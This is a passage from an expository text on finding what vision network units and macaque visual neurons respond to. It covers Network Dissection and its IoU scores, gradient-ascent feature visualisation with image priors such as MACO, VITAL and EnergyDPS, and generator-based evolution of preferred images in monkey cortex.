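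Zhou and colleagues found similar evidence with a version of Tanaka's reduction method. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and repeatedly removed whichever segment lowered the score least, stopping when the network misclassified the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs, but the window in only 21%.

### Network Dissection

Asking people to name units takes a lot of work when a network has thousands of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming in *Network Dissection*. They combined several existing datasets into one called Broden, which has 1,197 labels. People had outlined and labelled the objects, parts and materials in the images. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and a program labelled the colours.

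For each channel, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset exceed. It enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level. The marked pixels are the channel's mask. It then compares the mask with the pixels that carry each label, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the labelled region) ÷ (pixels in either)

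The intersection and union are each totaled over the dataset, excluding images that have no labels of the relevant type, such as object or texture. A channel is considered a detector for a label if their IoU is above 0.04. If several labels pass this threshold, the channel is assigned the one with the highest IoU.

Suppose a very small dataset has 200,000 pixels, so that a channel's mask covers 1,000 of them. Three of the labels might compare with the mask like this:

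| Label | Labelled pixels | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 | 0.167 |
| Head | 600 | 100 | 1,500 | 0.067 |
| Grass | 6,000 | 200 | 6,800 | 0.029 |

The channel gets the label "dog detector". "Head" also passes the cut-off but scores lower, and "grass" fails. But half of the mask lies outside any dog, and the mask misses four-fifths of the dog pixels.

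Real scores are in a similar range. On their project website, Bau and colleagues show a dog channel with an IoU of 0.203, and the best of their selected examples reaches 0.293. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method, calling the cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and the best scores unimpressive. The cut-off is lenient, since the channel in the example would have passed as a head detector if dogs had not been labelled. But the scores are low partly because of how they are defined. If a label covers 5% of the pixels and the mask only 0.5%, a channel would score just 0.1 even if its mask lay entirely within the labelled regions.

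A later test also suggests that a unit with a low score can be a fairly good detector. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, updated the method by using a second network instead of human labellers to outline 1,825 concepts. One unit in a scene-trained network had an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes, but its peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

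The number of labelled units depends on the network and the cut-off. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, another ImageNet classifier, 319 of 512 channels (62%) matched a concept, according to *Learned Features*. Of these, 91 were dog channels, so the labelled channels detect far fewer than 319 different concepts. For this reason, Bau and colleagues compared networks by the number of different concepts that at least one unit detected. They report that changing the cut-off alters these counts but not the networks' ranking.

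"Network Dissection" compared its automatic labels with human descriptions of units in a scene-trained network. In the last convolutional layer, people had found acceptable descriptions for 194 of 256 units. Raters judged the automatic label a good description for 71% of these units, and the human one for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden, the dataset that supplies the automatic labels, has too few words for simple patterns.

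### Rotating the axes

Naming single units assumes that they are the right things to name. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units, which would make the choice of single units arbitrary. Bau and colleagues used their scores to test this on a layer of 256 units.

The activations of the 256 units at one position define a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. Rotating the axes gives 256 new units, each a weighted mixture of the old ones. With two units, one for dogs and one for wheels, a rotation of 45 degrees gives the mixtures 0.71 × (dog + wheel) and 0.71 × (wheel − dog). The first responds to both dogs and wheels. The rotation loses no information, since the opposite rotation recovers the original activations. A network that applies the opposite rotation before the next layer gives the same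 outputs as the original network.

After a random rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If interpretable features lay in every direction, the number should have stayed about the same, so the network's own units seem to match interpretable features better than random directions do, at least for features labeled in Broden.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the rotation ten times on each of two other networks and again found fewer detectors. When they retrained the later layers, accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with unrotated ones, so a network can do its task about equally well whether or not its units are easy to name.

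Someone who sees only a unit's top images can overestimate how well it detects a concept. For some concepts, such as heads, the top patches of a rotated unit looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

### Patches instead of whole images

Vision transformers need a different kind of crop because their layout does not limit a unit to one region of the image. They cut an image into square patches, typically about 16 pixels wide, and any patch can receive information from any other. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined three such networks and annotated about 6,600 features by hand, covering all the layers. Single units in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, so the study took its features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active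 features.

Researchers commonly show only the whole images that most activate each feature. In the early layers, the annotators learned very little from these, because a feature was often active in only a few patches of an image, and sometimes in just one. When the annotators looked at the top patches instead, early features that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to be consistent. One first-layer feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside a patch, not when it was split between patches. This dependence on the patch grid would be very hard to notice in whole photographs.

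Later features had more to do with objects and their surroundings, so the annotators kept the whole image and its class label on display next to the patches. One of these features responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. The annotators had the most difficulty with the middle layers, where some features responded to things that are easier to see in the top images than to describe, such as the narrow space between two objects.

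### Missing triggers and features that occur together

Some image always ranks first, even if the collection contains nothing close to the image that would activate the unit most. Zhou and colleagues showed how much the choice of collection can matter by ranking a mixture of object and scene photographs by the average activation of a whole layer near the output. Object photographs made up 78 of the top 100 images for the object network but only 24 for the scene network, so a search of only the object photographs would have missed 76 of the scene network's top 100.

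Network Dissection can also miss a unit's trigger because it can only assign labels from its dataset, Broden. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual descriptions of units, points out the same limit. A unit that detects a clear feature gets a low score if Broden has no label for that feature. Some of VGG's 193 unlabelled channels may be such detectors.

Even when a collection includes the feature a unit responds to, the unit's top images may not identify it. If they all show a dog with a tennis ball, *Learned Features* notes, the unit could be responding to the dog, the ball or both. When the two are in different parts of the image, researchers can compare the activation map with the outline of each, or cover one of them. Zeiler and Fergus's network classified one such photograph as a Pomeranian, but when they covered the dog's face and not the ball, the classification changed to "tennis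 ball".

Outlining or covering a region can't show which of its properties a unit responds to. Bau and colleagues describe a unit that people called a "windows" detector and the program labelled "chequered", and a grid of window panes is both. A researcher would need images with only one of these properties, such as chequered cloth or a single-pane window, and the ranking can help only if the collection has enough of them.

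## Synthesising preferred images for network units

A search through a collection can only find images that already exist. With an artificial network, researchers can instead use gradient ascent to build a preferred image from scratch, which is called feature visualisation.

### Gradient ascent from noise

The gradient of a unit's activation contains one number for each pixel value. A program computes it by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

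1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.
4. Multiply the gradient by a small number, the step size, and add the result to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises much.

The search also needs a limit on the image, and researchers usually set one by subtracting a penalty from the activation:

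x∗ = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for the kinds of image the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Take the linear unit with two pixels and weights w = (1, −1), so that f(x) = w·x. Let R(x) be |x|², the sum of the squared pixel values, and let λ be 0.5. The gradient of f is w and the gradient of the penalty term is 2λx, which equals x here, so the gradient of the whole objective is w − x. With a step size of 0.2 and a mid-grey starting image, the search goes as follows:

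| Step | Image | Gradient | Activation | Activation minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | (0.36, −0.36) | (0.64, −0.64) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Limit | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to (1, −1). Without the penalty, each step would add (0.2, −0.2) and the search would never end. Doubling λ moves the end point to (0.5, −0.5), so for this unit the penalty changes the contrast of the preferred image but not its pattern.

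Starting from grey would fail for unit C, whose activation is the size of the brightness difference between two pixels. Both of its rectified inputs are off when the pixels are equal, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Adding random noise gets the search moving, but the noise also determines which maximum the search reaches. It ends at bright-dark if the left pixel starts slightly brighter and at dark-bright if the right one does.

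### Digits, cats and ImageNet classes

Erhan and colleagues used a fixed limit instead of a penalty, rescaling the image after each step to the average length of the training images. Their networks had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits or from patches of photographs 12 pixels across. Some third-layer units produced images resembling digits, and others produced corners. For each unit they tried nine random starts, and most led to roughly the same image. This surprised them, since a unit that deep could easily have had many separate peaks in activation. But when they used patches 20 pixels across, the search no longer settled on a single image. They suspected that it had done so before because the smaller images were so simple.

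Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tried the method on a much larger network, with a billion connections. They trained it without labels on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. They found the unit that best separated cat faces from other pictures and synthesised its preferred image, with the image vector's length fixed at 1. The result resembles a cat's face, and the unit became famous as the "cat neuron".

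The cat unit was much less reliable than its synthesised image suggests. It classified about 75% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no cat" every time. Le and colleagues also chose the unit and its threshold using the same test pictures, which inflates the score slightly. A unit for human faces did better, at 81.7%. When they removed frames with detectable faces from the training data, the best face unit reached only 72.5%, so the original face unit had learned a good deal from the faces in those frames.

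In a network trained on labelled images, each output unit corresponds to a known class, so there is no need to search for the unit that represents cats, for example. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to visualise the classes of an ImageNet network. Starting from a blank image, they maximised the class score minus the penalty used in the two-pixel example, λ|x|². The objects in the resulting images were discernible, often with several aspects of an object scattered across one image.

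They maximised each class's raw score rather than its probability. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If there are only two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second score to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.98 without adding any features of the first class to the picture. Pictures made by maximising the probability were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from raw scores, but thought this might be because the softmax is harder to optimise through.

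### Why unconstrained ascent gives unreadable patterns

With little or no penalty, the synthesised image usually fills with fine, high-contrast texture. An image has high frequencies where brightness alternates over a few pixels, and low frequencies where it changes gradually. These synthesised images have far more high-frequency content than photographs, which contain mostly low frequencies.

The number of pixels is part of the problem. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If a unit is roughly linear near some image, and its gradient has an average size of 0.01 per value, then changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 15, yet the change is too small to notice. The same effect helps to explain adversarial examples, in which an almost invisible pattern added to a photograph makes a network misclassify it.

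This explains why the patterns have no recognisable shape, but not why they are so fine. Olah and colleagues think the network's layout is an important cause. If a filter is 3 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the pixels in between lie under one. The gradient at each pixel adds up the contributions from the filter positions that cover it, so it tends to alternate between large and small values across the image. Repeated gradient steps then build up a chequered pattern.

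Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, suggested a different cause. In their measurements on photographs, the five first-layer edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds may therefore need larger weights on the high-frequency filters to give them a similar influence. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would change fine detail more than coarse shapes. They called this hypothesis tentative, and it is compatible with the other explanation.

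### Penalties and blurring

The penalty λ|x|² shrinks every pixel value towards zero. In the two-pixel example, each step removes 20% of every value before adding the new gradient. This prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but it shrinks fine and coarse patterns by the same proportion.

Blurring suppresses fine-grained noise. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A row of alternating values, 1, −1, 1, −1, becomes all zeros. A row with four pixels at 1 followed by four at −1 keeps its values except at the border, where 1 and −1 become 0.5 and −0.5. The blur removes the noise but also softens edges. Penalising total variation, the summed size of the differences between neighbouring pixels, has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which blurs less across large jumps in brightness, preserves edges better.

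Yosinski and colleagues alternated between a gradient step and a correction step, which could shrink the pixel values, blur the image, or set some pixels to zero. Almost every pixel has some small effect on the activation, so gradient ascent fills the background with faint patterns. To remove these patterns, they zeroed either the pixels closest to grey or those that contributed least to the activation, estimating each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient.

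Yosinski et al. (2015) tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. For the gorilla class, one combination produced mostly coarse shapes, another mostly fine detail, and another a few separate regions on an empty background. They recommended looking at all four styles together. They judged the pictures by eye and reported that a viewer could guess the class from a set of pictures in nearly every case.

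Their synthesised images also revealed a response to flowers that a ranking of photographs had missed. One channel's top nine photographs all showed dog faces, but its synthesised images partly resembled flowers, and the channel did respond to flowers on a blanket in a test photograph.

### Random shifts and frequency space

Another remedy is to move the image slightly at random before each gradient step. A pattern of one-pixel stripes, 1, −1, 1, −1, gives an activation of 4 in a unit whose weights match it. After a shift of one pixel, the stripes line up with the opposite weights and the activation becomes −4. These activations cancel when averaged over shifts, so the optimisation does not favour the pattern. Broader patterns still overlap with themselves after a small shift, so they remain in the image. Small rotations and changes of size work in the same way.

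Olah and colleagues combined such movements with a search in frequency space. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves. Each wave has a frequency, a direction, a magnitude (how strong its contrast is) and a phase (where its stripes lie). The program changes the numbers that describe the waves and converts the result to pixels each time it runs the network.

The program also scales the waves so that low frequencies change faster. If a coarse wave has a scale factor of 10 and a fine wave a factor of 1, equal gradients in the image change the coarse wave 100 times as much in one step, because the factor multiplies the gradient and then multiplies the resulting change when the program converts it back to pixels. Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together.

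The scaling matters more than the waves themselves. Plain gradient ascent on unscaled waves follows the same path as ascent on pixels, apart from the step size, just as turning a map doesn't change the steepest way up a hill. The procedure Zhu and Cangelosi describe has no scaling, so its cleaner pictures probably come more from the random shifts, rotations and resizing it also includes.

Changing the scale does not move the maxima of f, but it can change which one the search finds. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether changing the scale leads to better maxima or only reaches the same ones sooner, because the activation was often still rising slowly when they stopped. For most of the images in their article, they took 2,560 steps and randomly shifted each image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again.

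### Looking for several different maxima

One clear picture can be misleading if the unit also responds to other things. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started the search from different photographs to try to reach different maxima, with limited success. Olah and colleagues synthesised several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which favours images that differ from one another.

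To compare two images, they computed for each one how strongly every pair of channels in a layer was active at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j), summed over positions

The resulting table of numbers describes which textures occur together, but not where they are. The diversity term lowers the objective when two images have similar tables.

For one channel in the middle of InceptionV1, ordinary gradient ascent produced an image like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When several images were optimised to differ from one another, all had a fur-like texture, but several had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way. The dataset images that activated the channel most supported the idea that it responds to fur-like texture in general, since one showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. For another channel, the diverse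 images showed cats, foxes and cars. That channel is polysemantic, meaning it responds strongly to several unrelated features.

Like the blur, the diversity term can introduce artifacts. It can add unrelated details, such as eyes, because they make the images differ. It can also blend things a person would separate, such as different types of ball.

### Generator networks

Simple rules about smoothness say little about what photographs look like, so some researchers learn an image prior from photographs instead. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator network G, which turns a list of numbers z into an image. They kept G fixed and searched for the best z:

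z∗ = argmax f(G(z)), and x∗ = G(z∗)

Backpropagation gives the gradient for each pixel, then continues through G to give the gradient for each number in z. Because every candidate is an image that G can produce, the search cannot fill the image with arbitrary static. The results are far easier to recognise than those from blurring or shifting.

A generator that has learned to draw animals can also draw a whole animal when the unit responds to only one part of it. Because of this problem, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023) looked for a way to make readable pictures of what units in newer networks respond to without using a generator.

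### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

The frequency-space method that worked on InceptionV1 produced poor images for deeper networks and vision transformers. Fel and colleagues found that its images for a vision transformer had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Scaling had slowed the growth of fine patterns but not stopped it.

The MACO method fixes the magnitude of each Fourier component of the image at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. Studies of human vision motivated this choice, since people recognise objects mainly from phase. It also crops the image at random and adds a little noise before each optimisation step.

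This constraint restricts the picture less than a generator does, but still affects it. For a linear unit, the best phase for each wave is the one it has in the weight pattern. MACO's picture would therefore combine the phases of the weights with the magnitudes of an average photograph, instead of copying the weights. If the unit's weights contain only one fine grating, the picture still has to include all the other waves.

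Fel and colleagues made one picture for each of 500 ImageNet classes in each of three networks. MACO's pictures were closer to real photographs of the class than those from the older method, frequency-space ascent, according to two measures that compare activations in a network. They also tested the pictures on six other classifiers, which correctly classified 82 to 97% of MACO's pictures from a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, compared with 20 to 64% of the older method's. This suggests that MACO's pictures contain features that other networks also use, not just patterns that exploit one network. In a test with 174 people, MACO's pictures helped them predict a unit's response to photographs, while the older method's did not help significantly.

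### VITAL: matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches a synthesised image to reference images instead of maximising the unit's activation. For an output unit, the reference images are random photographs of its class, and for a unit inside the network they are the image patches that activate it most. VITAL adjusts the synthesised image until the activations in several earlier layers have about the same distribution as they do for the reference images.

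Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 7, 0 and 1 at four positions in a reference image, and 9, 8, 9 and 9 in the synthesised one. VITAL sorts both lists, giving 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8, 9, 9, 9, and changes the synthesised image to reduce the average squared difference between them, which is 53.25 here. Sorting removes the positions, so the synthesised image doesn't have to copy the layout of the reference, but it can't keep the channel highly active everywhere. This discourages the repeated copies of eyes or fur that often fill other synthesised images.

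The match would also include activations caused by the background. For example, an ear unit's reference images may all contain grass. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response.

For 1,000 ImageNet classes, Görgün and colleagues measured how often the visualised network assigned the pictures to the intended class. They then repeated the test with CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions. These are the results for ResNet50:

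| Images | Correct, ResNet50 | Correct, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-space ascent | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, an earlier method that matches simpler activation statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs that ResNet50 classifies correctly | – | 69.1% |

The scores in the first two rows can be low even though the pictures were made to maximise a class's score, because the same picture may raise another class's score even more. They are also much lower than MACO's scores on other networks in its own evaluation, which used a different version of ResNet and larger pictures, so such scores evidently depend a lot on the setup.

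VITAL's result with CLIP is the more informative one, because VITAL did not use CLIP to make the pictures. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's pictures as clearer. But for an output unit, the method starts from photographs of the right class, so we would expect the pictures to resemble that class. For a unit inside the network, the references come from a ranking, and VITAL is unlikely to show a trigger missing from the collection. Görgün and colleagues criticise generators because nobody can tell which parts of a picture come from the generator, but reference images raise a similar difficulty.

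### EnergyDPS: sampling from a diffusion model

A single best image is often unusual even among images that activate a unit strongly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore draw samples from a distribution of images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets the weight given to activation. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to p in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

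Suppose that 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. With β = 2, these groups make up about 43%, 32% and 26% of the samples, and with β = 4, about 3%, 14% and 84%. A larger β shifts the samples towards images with higher activations, while maximisation would select only from the last group.

The model of natural images is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it. At each stage, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that prediction, and nudges the unfinished image in that direction.

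The test used 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had extracted from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tuned each method so that its pictures activated the features about as strongly as the top four dataset images did. Average activations were 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO. EnergyDPS scored higher on two automatic measures of image quality. Four people and two AI models, who were not told which method had made each picture, also rated its pictures clearest.

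This comparison is fairer than most because the activations were matched, so EnergyDPS did not score better by producing images that activate the features less strongly. The quality measures are less convincing, because a diffusion model trained to imitate photographs should do well on them whichever feature it is visualising. Agreement among raters shows that the images have something recognisable in common, but not that the feature responds to it. EnergyDPS is also slower than direct optimisation and needs more memory.

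### What the prior adds to the picture

Even a simple penalty is an image prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues point out that the image with the highest f(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor is the prior, which makes some images more probable than others before the unit has any influence. In the two-pixel example it is exp(−|x|²/2), a separate bell curve for each pixel. A typical large image drawn from this prior would look like television static. Total variation favours smooth images, so smooth areas in the result may come from the penalty rather than the unit.

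A stronger prior can add recognisable objects that the unit doesn't respond to. For example, if the linear unit has a third pixel that it ignores, its weights are w = (1, −1, 0). Ascent with the λ|x|² penalty fades that pixel to grey, because only the penalty acts on it. But a generator trained on images in which the third pixel was always as bright as the first might only be able to make images of the form (z, −z, z). If z can't exceed 1, the preferred image is then (1, −1, 1), and the third pixel is fully bright although its weight is zero. Similarly, the preferred image for a unit that responds only to an animal's head might also show the body.

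A researcher can test for such additions by editing the picture. Turning the third pixel grey leaves the activation at 2, so that pixel does not affect the unit here. Covering an animal's body works in the same way, but removing only the texture of its fur is harder.

Weakening the prior also has a drawback, which Fel and colleagues measured by removing parts of MACO. The average class score rose from about 5.1 with cropping and noise to 8.2 without cropping and 11.7 without either, but the pictures became less like photographs and ended up unreadable. A network may also process such extreme images differently from photographs, so the highest activation is not necessarily the most useful one to explain.

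EnergyDPS shows that natural-looking images can activate a unit as strongly as photographs do, but it doesn't show what would activate the unit more strongly. A natural-image prior tends to exclude features that photographs never contain, even if a unit responds to them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a network's reliance on misleading cues may require images with unnatural frequencies.

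Using several priors can help to distinguish the unit's contribution to an image from the prior's. If an eye appears whether the prior is blurring, random shifts or a generator, it probably comes at least partly from the unit. The comparison is weaker when all the priors come from photographs. Animal heads in photographs nearly always have bodies attached, so every prior may add a body.

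## Synthesising preferred images for living neurons

Gradient ascent requires every weight between the pixels and the unit, and nobody knows these weights for a living neuron. A researcher could in principle estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and counting spikes, but a colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 values, so a single step would take almost 14 hours at four images a second. The estimate would also be useless, because changing one pixel alters the firing rate far less than the rate varies randomly between repeats of the same image.

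Researchers have found two ways round this. One is closed-loop evolution, in which a generator network produces a batch of images, researchers record the neuron's firing rate for each image, and a search algorithm uses those rates to choose the next batch. The other is to build a digital twin, a network trained to predict the neuron's responses. Researchers run gradient ascent on the twin and show the resulting image to the animal.

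### Climbing without a gradient

In the 1970s Erich Harth and Evangelia Tzanakou introduced Alopex, a procedure in which a computer adjusts a pattern of light according to a cell's responses. They used it to map receptive fields in frogs. Alopex changes all the points of the pattern slightly at once. It then tends to repeat each point's last change if the response rose and reverse that change if the response fell. Added randomness helps keep the search from getting stuck.

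The linear unit with two pixels and weights (1, −1) shows why this works. Suppose each pixel randomly becomes 0.1 brighter or 0.1 darker:

| Change in left pixel | Change in right pixel | Change in response | Left change × response change | Right change × response change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
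| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products average 0.01 for the left pixel and −0.01 for the right, in proportion to the weights. A search that follows these products therefore moves in the direction of the gradient on average, even though the weights are unknown. With thousands of pixels and a noisy neuron, the search moves very slowly.

Charles Connor and colleagues later studied macaque V4 and IT with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new stimuli from the most effective ones. In one study, they described the stimuli by the curvature and orientation of their surfaces in three dimensions. This makes the results easy to interpret but limits the search to the chosen family of shapes.

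### Evolving images in monkey cortex

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched a much larger space. Their generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image. It had learned from more than a million ImageNet photographs, and Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already used it on network units. The search worked like this:

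1. Generate 40 images, which at the start are random grey textures.
2. Show each image for a tenth of a second while the monkey looks at a fixed point. Count the neuron's spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears.
3. Keep the ten codes with the highest counts.
4. Make 30 new codes by combining parts of codes that scored well and changing some numbers at random.
5. Generate images from these 40 codes and go back to step 2.

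A search lasted up to 250 generations, or 10,000 presentations, and took one to three hours.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in IT, using six macaques. Some electrodes picked up a single neuron and others a small cluster, so each search targeted a recording site, not always a single neuron. In 45 of the searches, the response to the synthesised images changed significantly over the generations. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal, while responses to a fixed set of reference pictures changed little. In 24 searches, the best synthesised image evoked a stronger response than the best reference picture, by a statistically significant margin. The reverse was true in one search, and the other 21 showed no clear difference.

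Showing thousands of images only once each favours those that happened to appear when the neuron was unusually active. Ponce and colleagues therefore retested one neuron in posterior IT two days after the search for its preferred images. They showed it the best image from each generation and 2,550 natural pictures, each 10 to 12 times. Images from later generations still produced larger responses than those from earlier ones, so chance fluctuations in the neuron's activity do not explain the improvement.

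Three searches with this neuron on different days each produced an image of a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Five of the ten most effective natural pictures showed a monkey's head and torso. The synthesised images resemble a monkey only loosely, but they show which colours and shapes were enough to drive the neuron.

The site where a natural picture did better responded most to a photograph of the animals' daily caretaker in a protective mask and gown. The synthesised image looked somewhat like this person and was only 3.7% less effective. Ponce and colleagues also ran six searches in V1 of a seventh monkey, where they could check the results independently. The orientations in the part of the image within the receptive field had an average correlation of 0.59 with the site's tuning for striped patterns, compared with 0.01 for shuffled pairs.

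The searches were harder further along the visual pathway. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran 252 searches in two macaques. The response reached half its maximum after a median of 10.5 and 12 generations in the two monkeys at the border of V1 and V2, and after 17.5 and 16.4 generations in IT. The final images in IT evoked stronger responses than the first generation in 71% and 83% of searches, but stronger responses than reference pictures chosen for that site in only 61% and 55%. A good collection of photographs can therefore compete with an evolutionary search, at least within the length of a recording session.

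### Two generators for the same neuron

These images all came from one generator, and another might have produced different ones. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested this by running two searches at once for each site. One used DeePSim, the generator from the 2019 experiments, whose images mostly look like textures without complete objects. The other used BigGAN, which generates realistic images of objects. Of the 256 numbers in a BigGAN code, half determine the kind of object and half determine properties such as its pose and size.

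DeePSim is more flexible than BigGAN. When Wang and Ponce used both generators to imitate random photographs, DeePSim's images were much closer to the targets, while BigGAN tended to draw an object whatever the target was. But BigGAN's own images are more like photographs. Their distance from ImageNet was about 10, compared with about 197 for DeePSim's, on a measure that compares network activations for two sets of images (lower means more similar).

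Wang and Ponce recorded from V1, V4 and posterior IT in two macaques. They mixed the images from both searches in random order, so changes in the monkey's attention or the quality of the recording would affect both equally. Each image appeared once for 100 milliseconds, and its score was the firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, samples codes at random around a central code. It then moves the centre towards the codes that scored well and samples more widely along directions that have led to improvement.

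They ran 170 paired searches and kept 154, excluding sessions that were unstable or too short. A search counted as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

| Area | Sessions | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

This criterion puts BigGAN at a disadvantage, because its first images usually activated the sites more than DeePSim's did, leaving less room to improve. But the final firing rates show the same trend. In V1 and V4, the final texture images produced higher rates than the final object images. In the posterior IT sessions where both searches succeeded, the average rates were almost identical, at 0.821 of the session's maximum for textures and 0.820 for objects. Object searches there took about 18 generations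 to come close to their maximum, compared with 22 for texture searches.

BigGAN probably fails in V1 because receptive fields there are small. A V1 neuron responds to the contours in one small patch, and BigGAN can't easily change a patch without redrawing the object around it. But there were only ten V1 sessions, and two of the BigGAN searches count as successes under a laxer statistical threshold.

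### Shared motifs and whole-object labels

At one posterior IT site, BigGAN started with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface and no bird, yet this image produced about the same firing rate. The BigGAN image alone might suggest that the site detects birds, but a bird detector should have responded much less to the DeePSim image. Both images contained a similar curved edge, which in the BigGAN image was part of the bird's neck. The simplest explanation is that the site responds to the curve, and that BigGAN generated the rest of the bird because it can hardly generate a neck without one.

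The two images could also have had nothing in common, as with a polysemantic unit. To test this, Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best predicted each site's responses. The maps from the two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites. The final images were also more alike within a site than between sites, with similarities of 0.414 and 0.397 on a scale based on network activations. These differences are statistically reliable but small. They support the idea that IT sites often respond to local motifs that can appear in many objects, but they don't show that each site has just one motif.

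The preferred image also depends on when the experimenter counts spikes. In posterior IT, the final texture images produced more activity from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and the final object images produced more from about 110 milliseconds on. These differences cancelled out over the whole counting period.

In further experiments, which included two more monkeys, Wang and Ponce varied the final BigGAN image step by step in 10 to 20 directions. When the search had strongly raised the firing rate, 52% of the tuning curves that showed a clear effect were bell-shaped and 12% rose or fell steadily. When it had not, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% rose or fell steadily. A neuron whose response seems to rise steadily along some direction may therefore have a peak that the search never reached.

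The two generators differ in design, training and the look of their images, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. It does show that using only one generator would have been misleading. Using only BigGAN would have suggested that V1 neurons have no preferred image that a search could find, and the researchers would have missed that object pictures can drive posterior IT just as well if they had used only DeePSim.

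Wang and Ponce found that units in artificial networks behaved differently from neurons in posterior IT. DeePSim's images activated the units more than BigGAN's in every layer they tested, including the last, whose units represent object classes. This matters for digital twins because researchers often build them from such networks.

### Fitting a digital twin

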